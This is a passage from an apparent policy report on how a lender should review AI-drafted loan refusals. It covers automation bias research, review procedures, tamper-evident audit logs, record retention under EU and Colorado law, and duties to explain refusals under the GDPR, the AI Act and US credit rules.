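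Fluent writing may also make a draft more believable. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations increase a model's perceived credibility. But *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. Most experiments with planted errors put them in a third or a half of the items, so participants see far more errors than an officer who sees one in every 25 drafts. Detection rates from these experiments could therefore be too optimistic. The lung pathology trial is some evidence against this concern, since its model was wrong only 2.3% of the time and did little harm. However, its reviewers were specialists who could examine the sample and make the diagnosis themselves.

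When reviewers are short of time, checking is the easiest step to skip. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites research finding that people are especially likely to skip verification under a heavy mental load. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make the errors resulting from automation bias more severe. It did not make automation bias more frequent, but there were few cases, so the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency.

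Finally, some reviewers don't know enough to judge the output. Experience helped the radiologists but did not fully protect them. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that AI helps people in familiar areas but increases failures near the limits of their expertise. It adds that many remedies rely on people knowing where those limits are. A loan officer who has only assessed salaried applicants may read a self-employed applicant's accounts, find the draft convincing, and not realize that a more experienced colleague would object.

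### Judging the case before reading the draft

The lender can change the review to counter these causes, but sensible changes don't always work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of attempts to make people rely on AI only when it is right, counted seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect.

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the draft until the officer has formed a view. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals, in which reviewers must finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows both side by side, highlights the differences, and gives excerpts from the document as evidence for each of the AI's conclusions. Reviewers can flag wrong reasoning, and the tool logs their comments. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on one research paper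 but did not test whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

Other evidence is mildly encouraging. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites experiments in which "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept a suggestion, reduced over-reliance. But the dermatology doctors had also answered first, and they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the model was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This suggests that seeing the AI's opinion first is not always harmful.

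The main drawback is the time this takes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI that graded tests mostly graded all the tests themselves and compared the results. That check is thorough, but it leaves little reason to use the AI. The lender can save time by asking for a provisional decision and one main reason instead of a full write-up. The note also helps to prove real human involvement.

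Hiding the draft makes most sense when a refusal rests on a judgement, such as whether income is stable. It is less useful when the refusal rests on a fact that the officer can check on one payslip.

### Checking each claim against its source

A reviewer can check a claim faster if the draft gives the exact passage behind it. The Los Angeles assistant first extracted quotations from the case file, then searched for each one in the original documents and discarded any it couldn't find. It then wrote a recommendation from the remaining quotations. This prevents invented quotations, though the assistant can still misinterpret a real one.

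The assistant helped students most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was still within the time limit. Checking whether the collector's two documents agreed, which required looking in only a few places, became faster but hardly more accurate.

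Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When the model was wrong, the dermatology doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they saw no support for the model's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves rated the support, so the questions where they saw support may also have been harder. The result is still a serious warning for a lender that plans to rely on links to sources.

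The officer should therefore check whether the cited passage establishes the claim, not just whether it covers the same subject. In an example from Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, a summary of a witness's testimony stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited passage included the $10 million figure but did not specify life insurance. In a loan file, a statement showing one late salary payment supports "the March salary arrived late" but not "the applicant's income is unstable".

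Checking the claims in a draft summary won't reveal what the summary leaves out. Farzi and colleagues' prototype also has a model list the key facts in the full testimony, then shows the reviewer which ones are missing from the summary. This could save a lot of reading, as the transcripts average about 3,760 lines. But the prototype has not been tested with users, and the model that lists the facts can also miss some.

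Software that looks for bad citations can help reviewers, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best of five models, GPT-5, found 84.4% of them, with an F1 score of 55%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. All the models struggled with subtle errors. A law firm could use such a tool to decide which citations to check first, but it would still need to check the ones the tool doesn't flag.

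### Showing uncertainty

In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. That may be partly because a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used ratings from other models to help doctors judge advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The study gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted serious errors. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating, shown as a number and a traffic light, averaged the assessments of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

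The trial can't show whether the reminder or the rating helped, because the same doctors got both. A traffic light would also be risky for the lender, because if the models all made the same mistake, a wrong draft would get a green light. The lender could show only warnings, so that officers never see a green light and rush their review because of it.

### Showing the model's explanation

An explanation may help a reviewer find a flaw, but it may also persuade them that there is none. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from explanations. The 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. But that improvement is relative to people working alone, so it could come from people following good advice more often, and it doesn't show that explanations help them notice bad advice.

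Several experiments suggest that explanations often don't help reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* describes one by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites teams that sometimes deferred blindly to an AI after it gave an explanation. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

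The lender should probably show officers the relevant passages first and the model's argument last. Officers can check "three salary payments arrived late, in March, May and June" against three statements, but a well-written paragraph about the applicant's financial reliability gives them nothing definite to check and may not give the real reason for the recommendation.

### Training and checklists

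General training on AI offers limited protection. Bad advice still affected the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who had taken their 20-hour AI course, and the staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who knew that the generic model could discriminate. Neither study had an untrained or unwarned comparison group, so the training and the warning may have helped a little.

Practice on actual errors seems more promising. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. A new loan officer could review 20 old drafts, five of them with errors, and learn which errors they missed. This would give the officer a realistic idea of what the model gets wrong and what they tend to overlook. Bank and human resources staff told Gaudeul and colleagues that they lacked this kind of feedback and could not tell whether their AI-assisted decisions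 had been right.

A checklist helps a tired or hurried officer remember what to look for. The Los Angeles research offers indirect evidence. The court rejected none of the 92 cases in which a collector had asked for a default judgment, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case. In the experiment, unaided students had up to ten minutes and an explicit list of requirements, and they rejected 73% of the seriously defective cases. Worledge and colleagues think the list itself may have improved accuracy, but the students also had more time and fresh training, so the list's contribution is unknown.

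A checklist should ask for details from the documents, because an officer can tick "income checked" without opening them. An answer to "In which month was income lowest, and how much was it?" is harder to fake, and software can compare it with the bank statements. The list should stay short, since an officer with 40 boxes to fill will soon start filling them without thinking.

### Authority and time to disagree

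An officer who spots an error must also be willing to act on it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidelines, along with data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

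*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that officers' careers should not suffer under a speed target because they override the model. A lender can create this penalty by accident. If approving the model's recommendation takes two minutes and overriding it takes fifteen, an officer with a target of 20 files an hour can meet it with one override an hour but not with two. The lender could exclude overridden files from the target or set no individual speed targets. It should also let officers override without a manager's signature.

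Guidelines can't cover every case. The Berlin research institute HIIG, which studied how people and automated systems work together in lending, considers human judgement essential, particularly in ambiguous cases. An officer therefore needs an option besides "agree" and "override", such as passing the file to a specialist or asking the applicant for another document.

Reviewers who do well in a test also may not keep doing well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Most of the experiments on reviewers lasted a single session, so they can't show how an officer behaves after a year of reading drafts.

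### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second officer reads every draft after the first. If each independently misses 30% of the errors, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. Of the lender's 80 wrong drafts a week, both officers would miss about 7, compared with 24 for one officer alone.

The real figure is higher because both officers read the same draft. A well-argued mistake that persuades the first officer will probably persuade the second as well. Say that 80% of the errors are plain, such as a wrong salary figure, and each officer misses 15% of them. The other 20% are in persuasive passages, and each officer misses 90% of those. Each officer's overall miss rate is still

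0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 30%

but the share that both miss is

0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 1.8% + 16.2% = 18%

That leaves about 14 wrong drafts a week, twice as many as the simple calculation gives. In general, if m is the chance that an officer misses a particular error, the share of errors that two equally good officers both miss is the square of the average m plus the variance of m, which is zero only when every error is equally hard to see.

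This calculation assumes that the officers don't influence each other. The second officer may read less carefully if they can see the first one's signature, and the first may read less carefully because someone else will check the file. Both effects would push the figure above 18%.

A second reading of all 2,000 drafts at six minutes each takes 200 hours. If it catches only ten more errors, that is about 20 hours of work per error. The lender would probably gain more by spending some of that time on a slower first review.

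If it does want a second reviewer, it should make the two reviews as different as possible. The first officer could check the draft's claims, while the second reads the file without seeing the draft or the first officer's decision. In Litvak's experiment with AI reviewers, the best single system found 71 of 100 planted errors, but all the systems together found 93 because they tended to miss different ones. Litvak did not count false alarms, however, and each additional reviewer is likely to raise more.

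### A review procedure for the loan officer

The following procedure applies to recommended refusals that rest on a judgement. The software hides the draft until the officer has finished the first step.

| Step | What the officer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form a view | Reads the application form, proof of income, bank statements and credit report, then writes down a provisional decision and the main reason for it | 5 |
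| 2. Compare | Opens the draft and marks each point where it differs from the note | 1 |
| 3. Check the claims | Opens the source of each important figure and each reason for refusal, and asks whether it establishes the claim | 4 |
| 4. Look for omissions | Goes through a short list of things that drafts leave out, such as a letter from the applicant, a second income or a one-off cause of a missed payment | 2 |
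| 5. Decide | Approves, refuses or passes the file to a specialist, and writes the reason in their own words with the page that supports it | 2 |
| Total | | 14 |

The four minutes for step 3 are based loosely on timings from the Los Angeles experiment, which imply that aided students spent about 37 seconds on each requirement. At that rate, six claims would take just under four minutes. The other times are estimates for a simple file, and the lender should replace them with its own measurements. A file in which unstable income is the main issue could easily take 20 minutes, because the officer has to work through six months of statements in step 1.

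Reviewing the 600 recommended refusals at 14 minutes each would take 140 hours a week instead of the 60 in the lender's plan. The 30 hours for approvals bring the total to 170, so the lender would need two more full-time officers.

It can reduce this by sorting refusals according to the reason in the draft. Suppose 400 of the 600 depend on a fact that officers can check against a document, such as an income below the published minimum. For those, officers could do only steps 3 and 5, which take six minutes per file. The other 200 would get the full procedure. Refusals would then take about 87 hours in total, or 27 more than planned. However, officers would no longer look for omissions in those 400 files, and a second income that the model overlooked could put an applicant above the minimum. Adding step 4 for those files would take another 13 hours.

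The lender should also time its officers on similar files without a model's draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-generated reply to a patient than writing their own, based on a comparison of AI-generated replies with real ones. If a loan officer can assess and write up an ordinary refusal in 12 minutes, a 14-minute review of the model's draft adds two minutes per file, and the lender would need a gain in accuracy to justify using the model for refusals.

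## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

A careful review is of little use as evidence if the lender can't show later what the officer read, found and decided. By the time an applicant's lawyer asks, the officer may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model. The lender therefore needs documentation in three layers:

- *The system.* This layer covers the model's purpose, its known limits, its test results and the provider's instructions. Much of it comes from the vendor. Under the Act passed by the Colorado General Assembly, a developer must describe the categories of training data and the known harmful uses, and must tell the deployer if it withholds information that the deployer needs for its disclosures.
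- *The process.* This layer sets out who reviews which drafts, by what criteria, and where an officer sends a case they can't settle. The lender's rule that officers form a view before they open the draft belongs here.
- *The single case.* This layer covers what happened to one application.

The first two layers mostly describe intentions. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies of accountability for language models and note that a provider's description of a model covers one release, while the system in use may have changed since then through new prompts or further training. For the same reason, the lender should keep every dated version of its own rules. A record marked "reviewed under the refusal procedure" is of little use if the lender has since rewritten the procedure and saved only the new text.

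### The record of one refusal

The EU AI Act lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification (European Commission, *Article 12*). These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit models, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording how an individual output came about, so a lender has to choose its own fields.

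The table shows a record for an invented applicant who earns $2,400 a month after tax and wants a loan with repayments of $310 a month. The lender's policy is to refuse a loan if the applicant's total repayments would exceed 45% of income.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which system wrote the draft? | Loan reviewer 4.2, with the provider's identifier for the underlying model |
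| Settings | How had the lender configured it? | Temperature 0; at most 900 tokens |
| Full prompt | What text did the model receive? | Instructions, version 31, and all the text that software extracted from the file |
| Retrieved documents | What else did the software look up? | Lending policy, version 18, sections 3 and 5 |
| Output | What did the officer see? | Unedited draft: refuse because income is unstable; repayments are 42% of income |
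| Time | When did each step happen? | 9 March 2027: file opened 10:02, first view saved and draft opened 10:09, decision signed 10:21 |
| Reviewer | Who decided, and with what authority? | Officer 117, trained on refusals, can override without a manager |
| First view | What did the officer think before reading the draft? | "Probably refuse. Repayments look too high with the car loan." |
| Other material consulted | What did the officer use besides the draft? | Six months of bank statements, two payslips, credit report |
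| Changes | What did the officer correct? | Removed "unstable income", since all six salaries arrived and only one was late; added a car loan of $180 a month that the draft had missed |
| Reasons | On what grounds did the officer decide? | "Repayments would be $1,190 out of $2,400, or 50%. The limit is 45%. Car loan: February statement, page 2." |
| Final decision | What did the lender do? | Refused; letter sent 10 March |

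The officer's decision and the model's draft were both "refuse", so a record of the outcome alone would show agreement. But the draft gave a wrong reason and left out the real one. Without the car loan, the repayments are $1,010, or 42% of income, which is within the limit.

The lender should store the exact prompt the model received, even though the original documents are already in the file. If the software that reads scanned payslips turned $2,400 into $2,040, the model may have summarised its input correctly, and only the stored prompt would show where the error arose.

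### Linking cases to the history of the system

The case record identifies version 4.2 but not who approved that version or what changed when it went live. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses two invented incidents to show why these details matter.

In one example, a bank's chatbot answers customers' questions about mortgages. A customer follows its recommendation, and the bank's underwriters later find that the product doesn't suit the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was serving that group of customers, which prompt template and settings it used, who approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is spread across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

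The second incident is closer to the lender's situation. An assistant drafts notes and follow-up plans for doctors, who are supposed to check them. Months later, the safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up, often after visits for which the assistant drafted the note. The investigators need the same technical history as the bank, but they also need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with hardly any edits, which a log of software changes wouldn't show.

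Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail with three parts:

- *Capture.* Small programs attached to existing software write an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a new version going live or a change to the prompt template. People add entries for their own decisions, including approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose). Each of these entries gives the person responsible, their reasons and what the decision covers.
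- *Store.* All entries go into one log in time order, with shared identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment.
- *Use.* An auditor filters the log by identifier and reconstructs what was running on a given day. Software can also enforce rules, for example that no version goes live without an earlier approval.

The lender's trail might show that staff approved version 4.2 in January and changed its instructions on 1 March. If drafts that wrongly cite unstable income became common in the following week, the lender would have good reason to suspect the new instructions. It would still have to test them, because the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the errors.

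Ojewale and colleagues also wrote an open-source program that implements part of the design, and report that adding it to existing software takes little work. They did not study whether this kind of audit trail helps investigators reach better conclusions, and call for research on how auditors and regulators would use one.

### Making tampering detectable

Anyone who can edit a log can alter it after a complaint to make the record look better. The first protection is an append-only log, in which staff can add entries but not change or delete them. They correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the old one. An administrator with enough access may still be able to bypass this restriction.

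A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ + hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and + means that the two texts are joined. The first entry uses a fixed word in place of an earlier hash.

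Suppose entry 500 shows that an officer signed a refusal after two minutes, and a manager later changes the time to twelve. The text of entry 500 no longer matches its hash. If the manager recalculates the hash, the new one won't match the copy of the old one stored in entry 501. A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the first mismatch.

A manager with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards, or delete the most recent entries, and the remaining chain would still be consistent. The lender can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every evening. If anyone later rewrote an entry from before that evening, the chain would no longer match the hash held outside. Ojewale and colleagues mention this option and digital signatures, which show who wrote each entry.

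Hashing cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If an officer records having read bank statements they never opened, the hash chain will preserve the false entry.

### Who has to supply each record

The lender can't create all of these records itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues bring their findings together in a framework, the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, that assigns records to four layers and identifies who is accountable for each:

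| Layer | Main records | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, training data, known risks | Provider of the model and anyone who trained it further |
| Application | Prompts, retrieved documents, filters, logs of outputs | Developer of the application and the deployer |
| Human review | Reviews, overrides and referrals | Deployer and the professional who reviews |
| Governance | Roles, audits, incidents, complaints | Deployer |

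Records can help an organisation fix its system as well as defend past decisions. Chaturvedi and colleagues trace a medical query through the layers. In their example, a clinician removes one unsupported sentence from a model's summary and records why. A later audit finds that the system repeatedly declines to answer a certain kind of question, and the hospital reconfigures the system. The lender could search its records for other corrections of missed car loans to find out whether its model often overlooks them.

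According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, the weakest link is between the application and the model, because a deployer has no authority over the model's provider. The deployer can choose another model, rely on what regulation requires, or negotiate a contract. A lender should therefore agree on terms for version identifiers, notice of changes and access to logs before it signs, while it still has some bargaining power.

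The framework is a synthesis of other people's work, and nobody has tested it in practice. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of their 122 studies as high quality. The framework also depends on a person reviewing each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't cover the 1,100 approvals a week that go through unread under the lender's plan.

### Why a rerun may give a different draft

For three reasons, the lender may get a different draft if it reruns the 9 March prompt a year later, even if it has stored every field.

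The first source of variation is random sampling at temperatures above zero. Storing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, removes some but not all of this variation.

The second is rounding, which caused the 80 different descriptions of Feynman at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests. But the lender doesn't choose which other customers' prompts share its batch, and it can't record them.

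Rounding matters most when the model gives several tokens substantial probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several types of processor and found it negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If "stable" and "irregular" are about equally probable as descriptions of an applicant's income, a rerun could easily replace one with the other. The drafts that are hardest to reproduce may therefore include many from the borderline cases that applicants dispute.

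The third reason is that the provider may have changed the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently release a new version under the same name. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each output to help users notice changes, and the lender should store it. But a fingerprint only shows that something changed and can't restore the old model.

Colorado's Act helps deployers somewhat by requiring developers to notify them of material updates within a reasonable time. This duty covers products that the developer marketed, configured or contracted for use in consequential decisions. It probably applies to the vendor of a loan-review product, but perhaps not to the company whose general-purpose model the product uses. A lender that needs exact reruns would have to keep a copy of an open model and run it on fixed hardware, with somewhat slower software that prevents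 batching from changing the output.

If a rerun does differ, the lender has to decide whether the difference matters. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, uses two measures. One is the normalised edit distance,

d = ED / max(length of text 1, length of text 2)

where ED is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The other is factual drift, which counts changes in cited sources or in numbers. The lender needs the second measure. In a draft of 2,000 characters, changing an income of $2,400 to $2,900 gives d = 1/2,000 = 0.0005, which looks negligible but could reverse the decision. A complete rewording that keeps every fact would have a much larger d and might not matter at all.

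*LLM Output Drift* also claims that regulators demand proof that repeated runs give identical outputs, but the record-keeping articles of the AI Act require only logs and documentation. A lender that has stored the original draft can show what the officer saw without generating it again.

Even if an identical rerun produced "unstable income" again, the lender still wouldn't know why the model produced it. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail establishes the order of events but doesn't explain what caused them. That does limited harm in this case, because the officer refused the loan for a reason that anyone can check on the February statement.

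### How long to keep the records

The AI Act and Colorado's Act set different minimum periods:

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
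| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Colorado | Deployer | Records needed to show compliance | Three years after the decision |
| Colorado | Developer | Records needed to show compliance, including version identifiers, lists of changes and update notices | Three years after creating the record |

The duties in Article 18 and the other two articles start with the rest of the high-risk rules in December 2027, eleven months after Colorado's.

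If a lender keeps its logs for only six months, an applicant who complains about a refusal in the seventh month could find that the lender has already deleted them. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the deployer's duties, also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. For loans, that period arguably covers the time in which an applicant can still bring a claim. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, so a bank should check that law for the period. Data protection law can also change the period.

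Article 26(6) covers only logs that the system generates automatically and that the deployer controls. If officers type their reasons into a separate program, those notes may fall outside the article, although they are the best evidence of a real review. If the vendor hosts the system, the vendor may control the logs, and the lender should arrange to copy them before the vendor deletes them.

Colorado's two periods can also end years apart. Suppose a developer records the details of version 4.2 in January 2027 and the lender refuses an applicant with that version in December 2029. The developer may delete its record in January 2030, but the lender has to be able to show compliance until December 2032. The lender should save its own copy of each version's details when it starts using that version.

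### Storing enough without storing everything

At 2,000 applications a week, three years of case records cover about 312,000 applications, many with details of people's salaries, debts and spending. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that the record that makes a decision traceable is itself sensitive, and that no law or standard they examined resolves this tension between traceability and data minimisation.

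Trade secrets and lawsuits also create conflicting pressures on record-keeping. A vendor may refuse to reveal the instructions it wrote for the model. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant records, so a log that proves one review was careful may also show that many others were not. Deleting records early to avoid embarrassment is a poor solution because it may breach a retention duty and destroys records the lender needs for its defence. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting anything relevant.

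Selective storage reduces these conflicts. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the main log should contain hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. They prefer metadata to raw text, but a lender should still keep some raw text. A hash can confirm that a copy of the draft is genuine, but it can't recreate a deleted draft, and rerunning the model may not recreate it either.

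The lender could divide its material as follows:

- The main log holds identifiers, versions, times, the decision and hashes. Auditors and managers can search it without seeing anyone's bank statements.
- A restricted store holds the full prompt, the draft and the officer's notes. Only a few people can open it, and each access creates a new entry in the main log.
- The original documents stay in the loan file. The case record points to them and includes their hashes, so the lender doesn't need a second copy.

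This arrangement also lets the lender delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the prompt, draft and notes from the restricted store. The chain still works because it contains only their hashes. Somebody could recover a short item, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible date. The lender needs to prevent this, and can do so by adding a long random string to each item before hashing it and deleting the string together with the item.

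To protect trade secrets, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers, where the vendor keeps its instructions private but gives the lender a signed reference containing their hash. If a court or auditor later obtains the instructions, it can use the hash to check that they are the ones that applied on 9 March. The contract should require the vendor to retain the instructions, because they can't be recovered from the hash. Colorado's Act lets developers and deployers protect trade secrets, but a deployer that withholds information from an applicant for this reason must tell the applicant so.

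The lender needs a way to suspend deletion of files relevant to a lawsuit. This is simple if one applicant sues over one loan. A claim that the lender discriminates against applicants from one district could require it to preserve thousands of files, including those of approved applicants for comparison.

### How records go wrong

An officer who writes the reasons after a complaint arrives may honestly believe them, but by then they know which reason the lender needs. If the record gives separate times for the first view, the draft and the decision, a reader can see which notes were written late. An officer may later remember something useful, so the lender should allow additions but store them as new entries with their own dates.

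Identical review notes are another warning sign, though they do not always prove that a review was careless. If forty applicants earn less than the published minimum, their notes will naturally be similar, as long as each gives the applicant's income and the page where the officer found it. Forty copies of "File reviewed, agree with recommendation" are no evidence that anybody opened a file. Drop-down menus of standard reasons make the problem worse because they save time by producing identical notes.

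A missing model version can be hard to spot because the field may contain a name such as "latest", which can refer to one model in March and another in June. In Colorado, a refused applicant covered by the Act can ask for the system's name, its version number where there is one, and its developer. A lender that recorded "latest" couldn't answer reliably or tell whether the drafts that applicants complain about came from the version it had tested.

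A log of clicks is not evidence that a reviewer exercised judgement. It may show that the officer had the bank statements open for seven minutes, but the officer could have been on the phone during that time. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. A click log can look the same for both. Recording every mouse movement wouldn't solve this, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for monitoring workers.

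Clicks are more useful for disproving a claim than for supporting one. If the officer's note cites bank statements that the log shows nobody opened, something is wrong. To show that the officer thought about the case, the lender needs details that the officer could have got only from the file, such as the $180 car loan that the draft had missed.

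## Giving reasons for a decision that a model influenced

The applicant whom the lender refused on 9 March 2027 will probably ask why. People often confuse three kinds of answer:

- *An explanation of the computation* traces the draft back through the model's parameters. Nobody can do this fully for a large language model.
- *An explanation of the procedure* tells the applicant which documents the model read, how the lender used the draft, and who made the decision.
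- *A justification of the decision* gives facts about the applicant and the criteria the lender applied to them. Here, repayments would take about 50% of the applicant's income, and the lender's limit is 45%.

The lender can justify this refusal without understanding the model's computation. Even a perfect trace of it might show only that certain words in a bank statement made the word "unstable" more probable, which is not a valid reason to refuse a loan.

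### What the GDPR requires when a machine decides

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The leading case on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

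An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already met its obligation, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought the agency should disclose the personal data behind each factor, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the disclosure.

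The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the passage quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. The court did not require the formula, and a complex one would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Trade secrets do not excuse the company from answering. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a dispute about them can go to closed proceedings, where the authority or court weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

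The words "actually applied" are a problem for a lender that lets a language model decide alone. Dun & Bradstreet could identify the principles it applied from its own formula, but the lender has only the instructions it gave the model. It can tell an applicant that it instructed the model to apply a 45% limit, but it can't be sure that the model did so in their case. Nobody yet knows whether a court would accept the instructions as an adequate answer.

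Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this information only for solely automated decisions. If an officer really decided to refuse the loan, the lender may not have to give the applicant this information. But approvals that no officer reads are solely automated, so those applicants could ask how the model used their data.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person made the decision. The system must be listed in Annex III, and critical infrastructure systems are excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

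A careful review may therefore exempt the lender from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but not from Article 86 of the AI Act. The lender could argue that an officer who decided on independent grounds did not base the decision on the model's output. Refusing an explanation for that reason would be risky, because the lender would have to prove it for each applicant.

Article 86 does not define "main elements". The natural reading is that the lender must give the facts and criteria behind the refusal and describe what the model did, but doesn't have to explain the computation. The right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so loan applicants probably can't use it before December 2027. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which national laws put into effect, provides a separate right to an explanation when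 a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

### The reasons a US lender must state

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to justify refusing credit. A lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

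Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered. According to a passage quoted by CDIA, the trade association for US credit bureaus, a lender must "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

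The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Bureau took the position that a lender could not use an algorithm so complex that it prevented the lender from identifying and giving its specific reasons for a refusal. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned that ticking a reason on the Bureau's sample form was enough only if that reason was specific and was a principal reason for the decision. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.

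CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, so a lender should not cite either as current guidance. But the circulars only interpreted existing duties, and withdrawing them did not change ECOA or Regulation B. A lender could now argue that the Bureau had read the law too strictly, but it would still have to explain how a reason it cannot identify could be "specific".

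### What Colorado proposed

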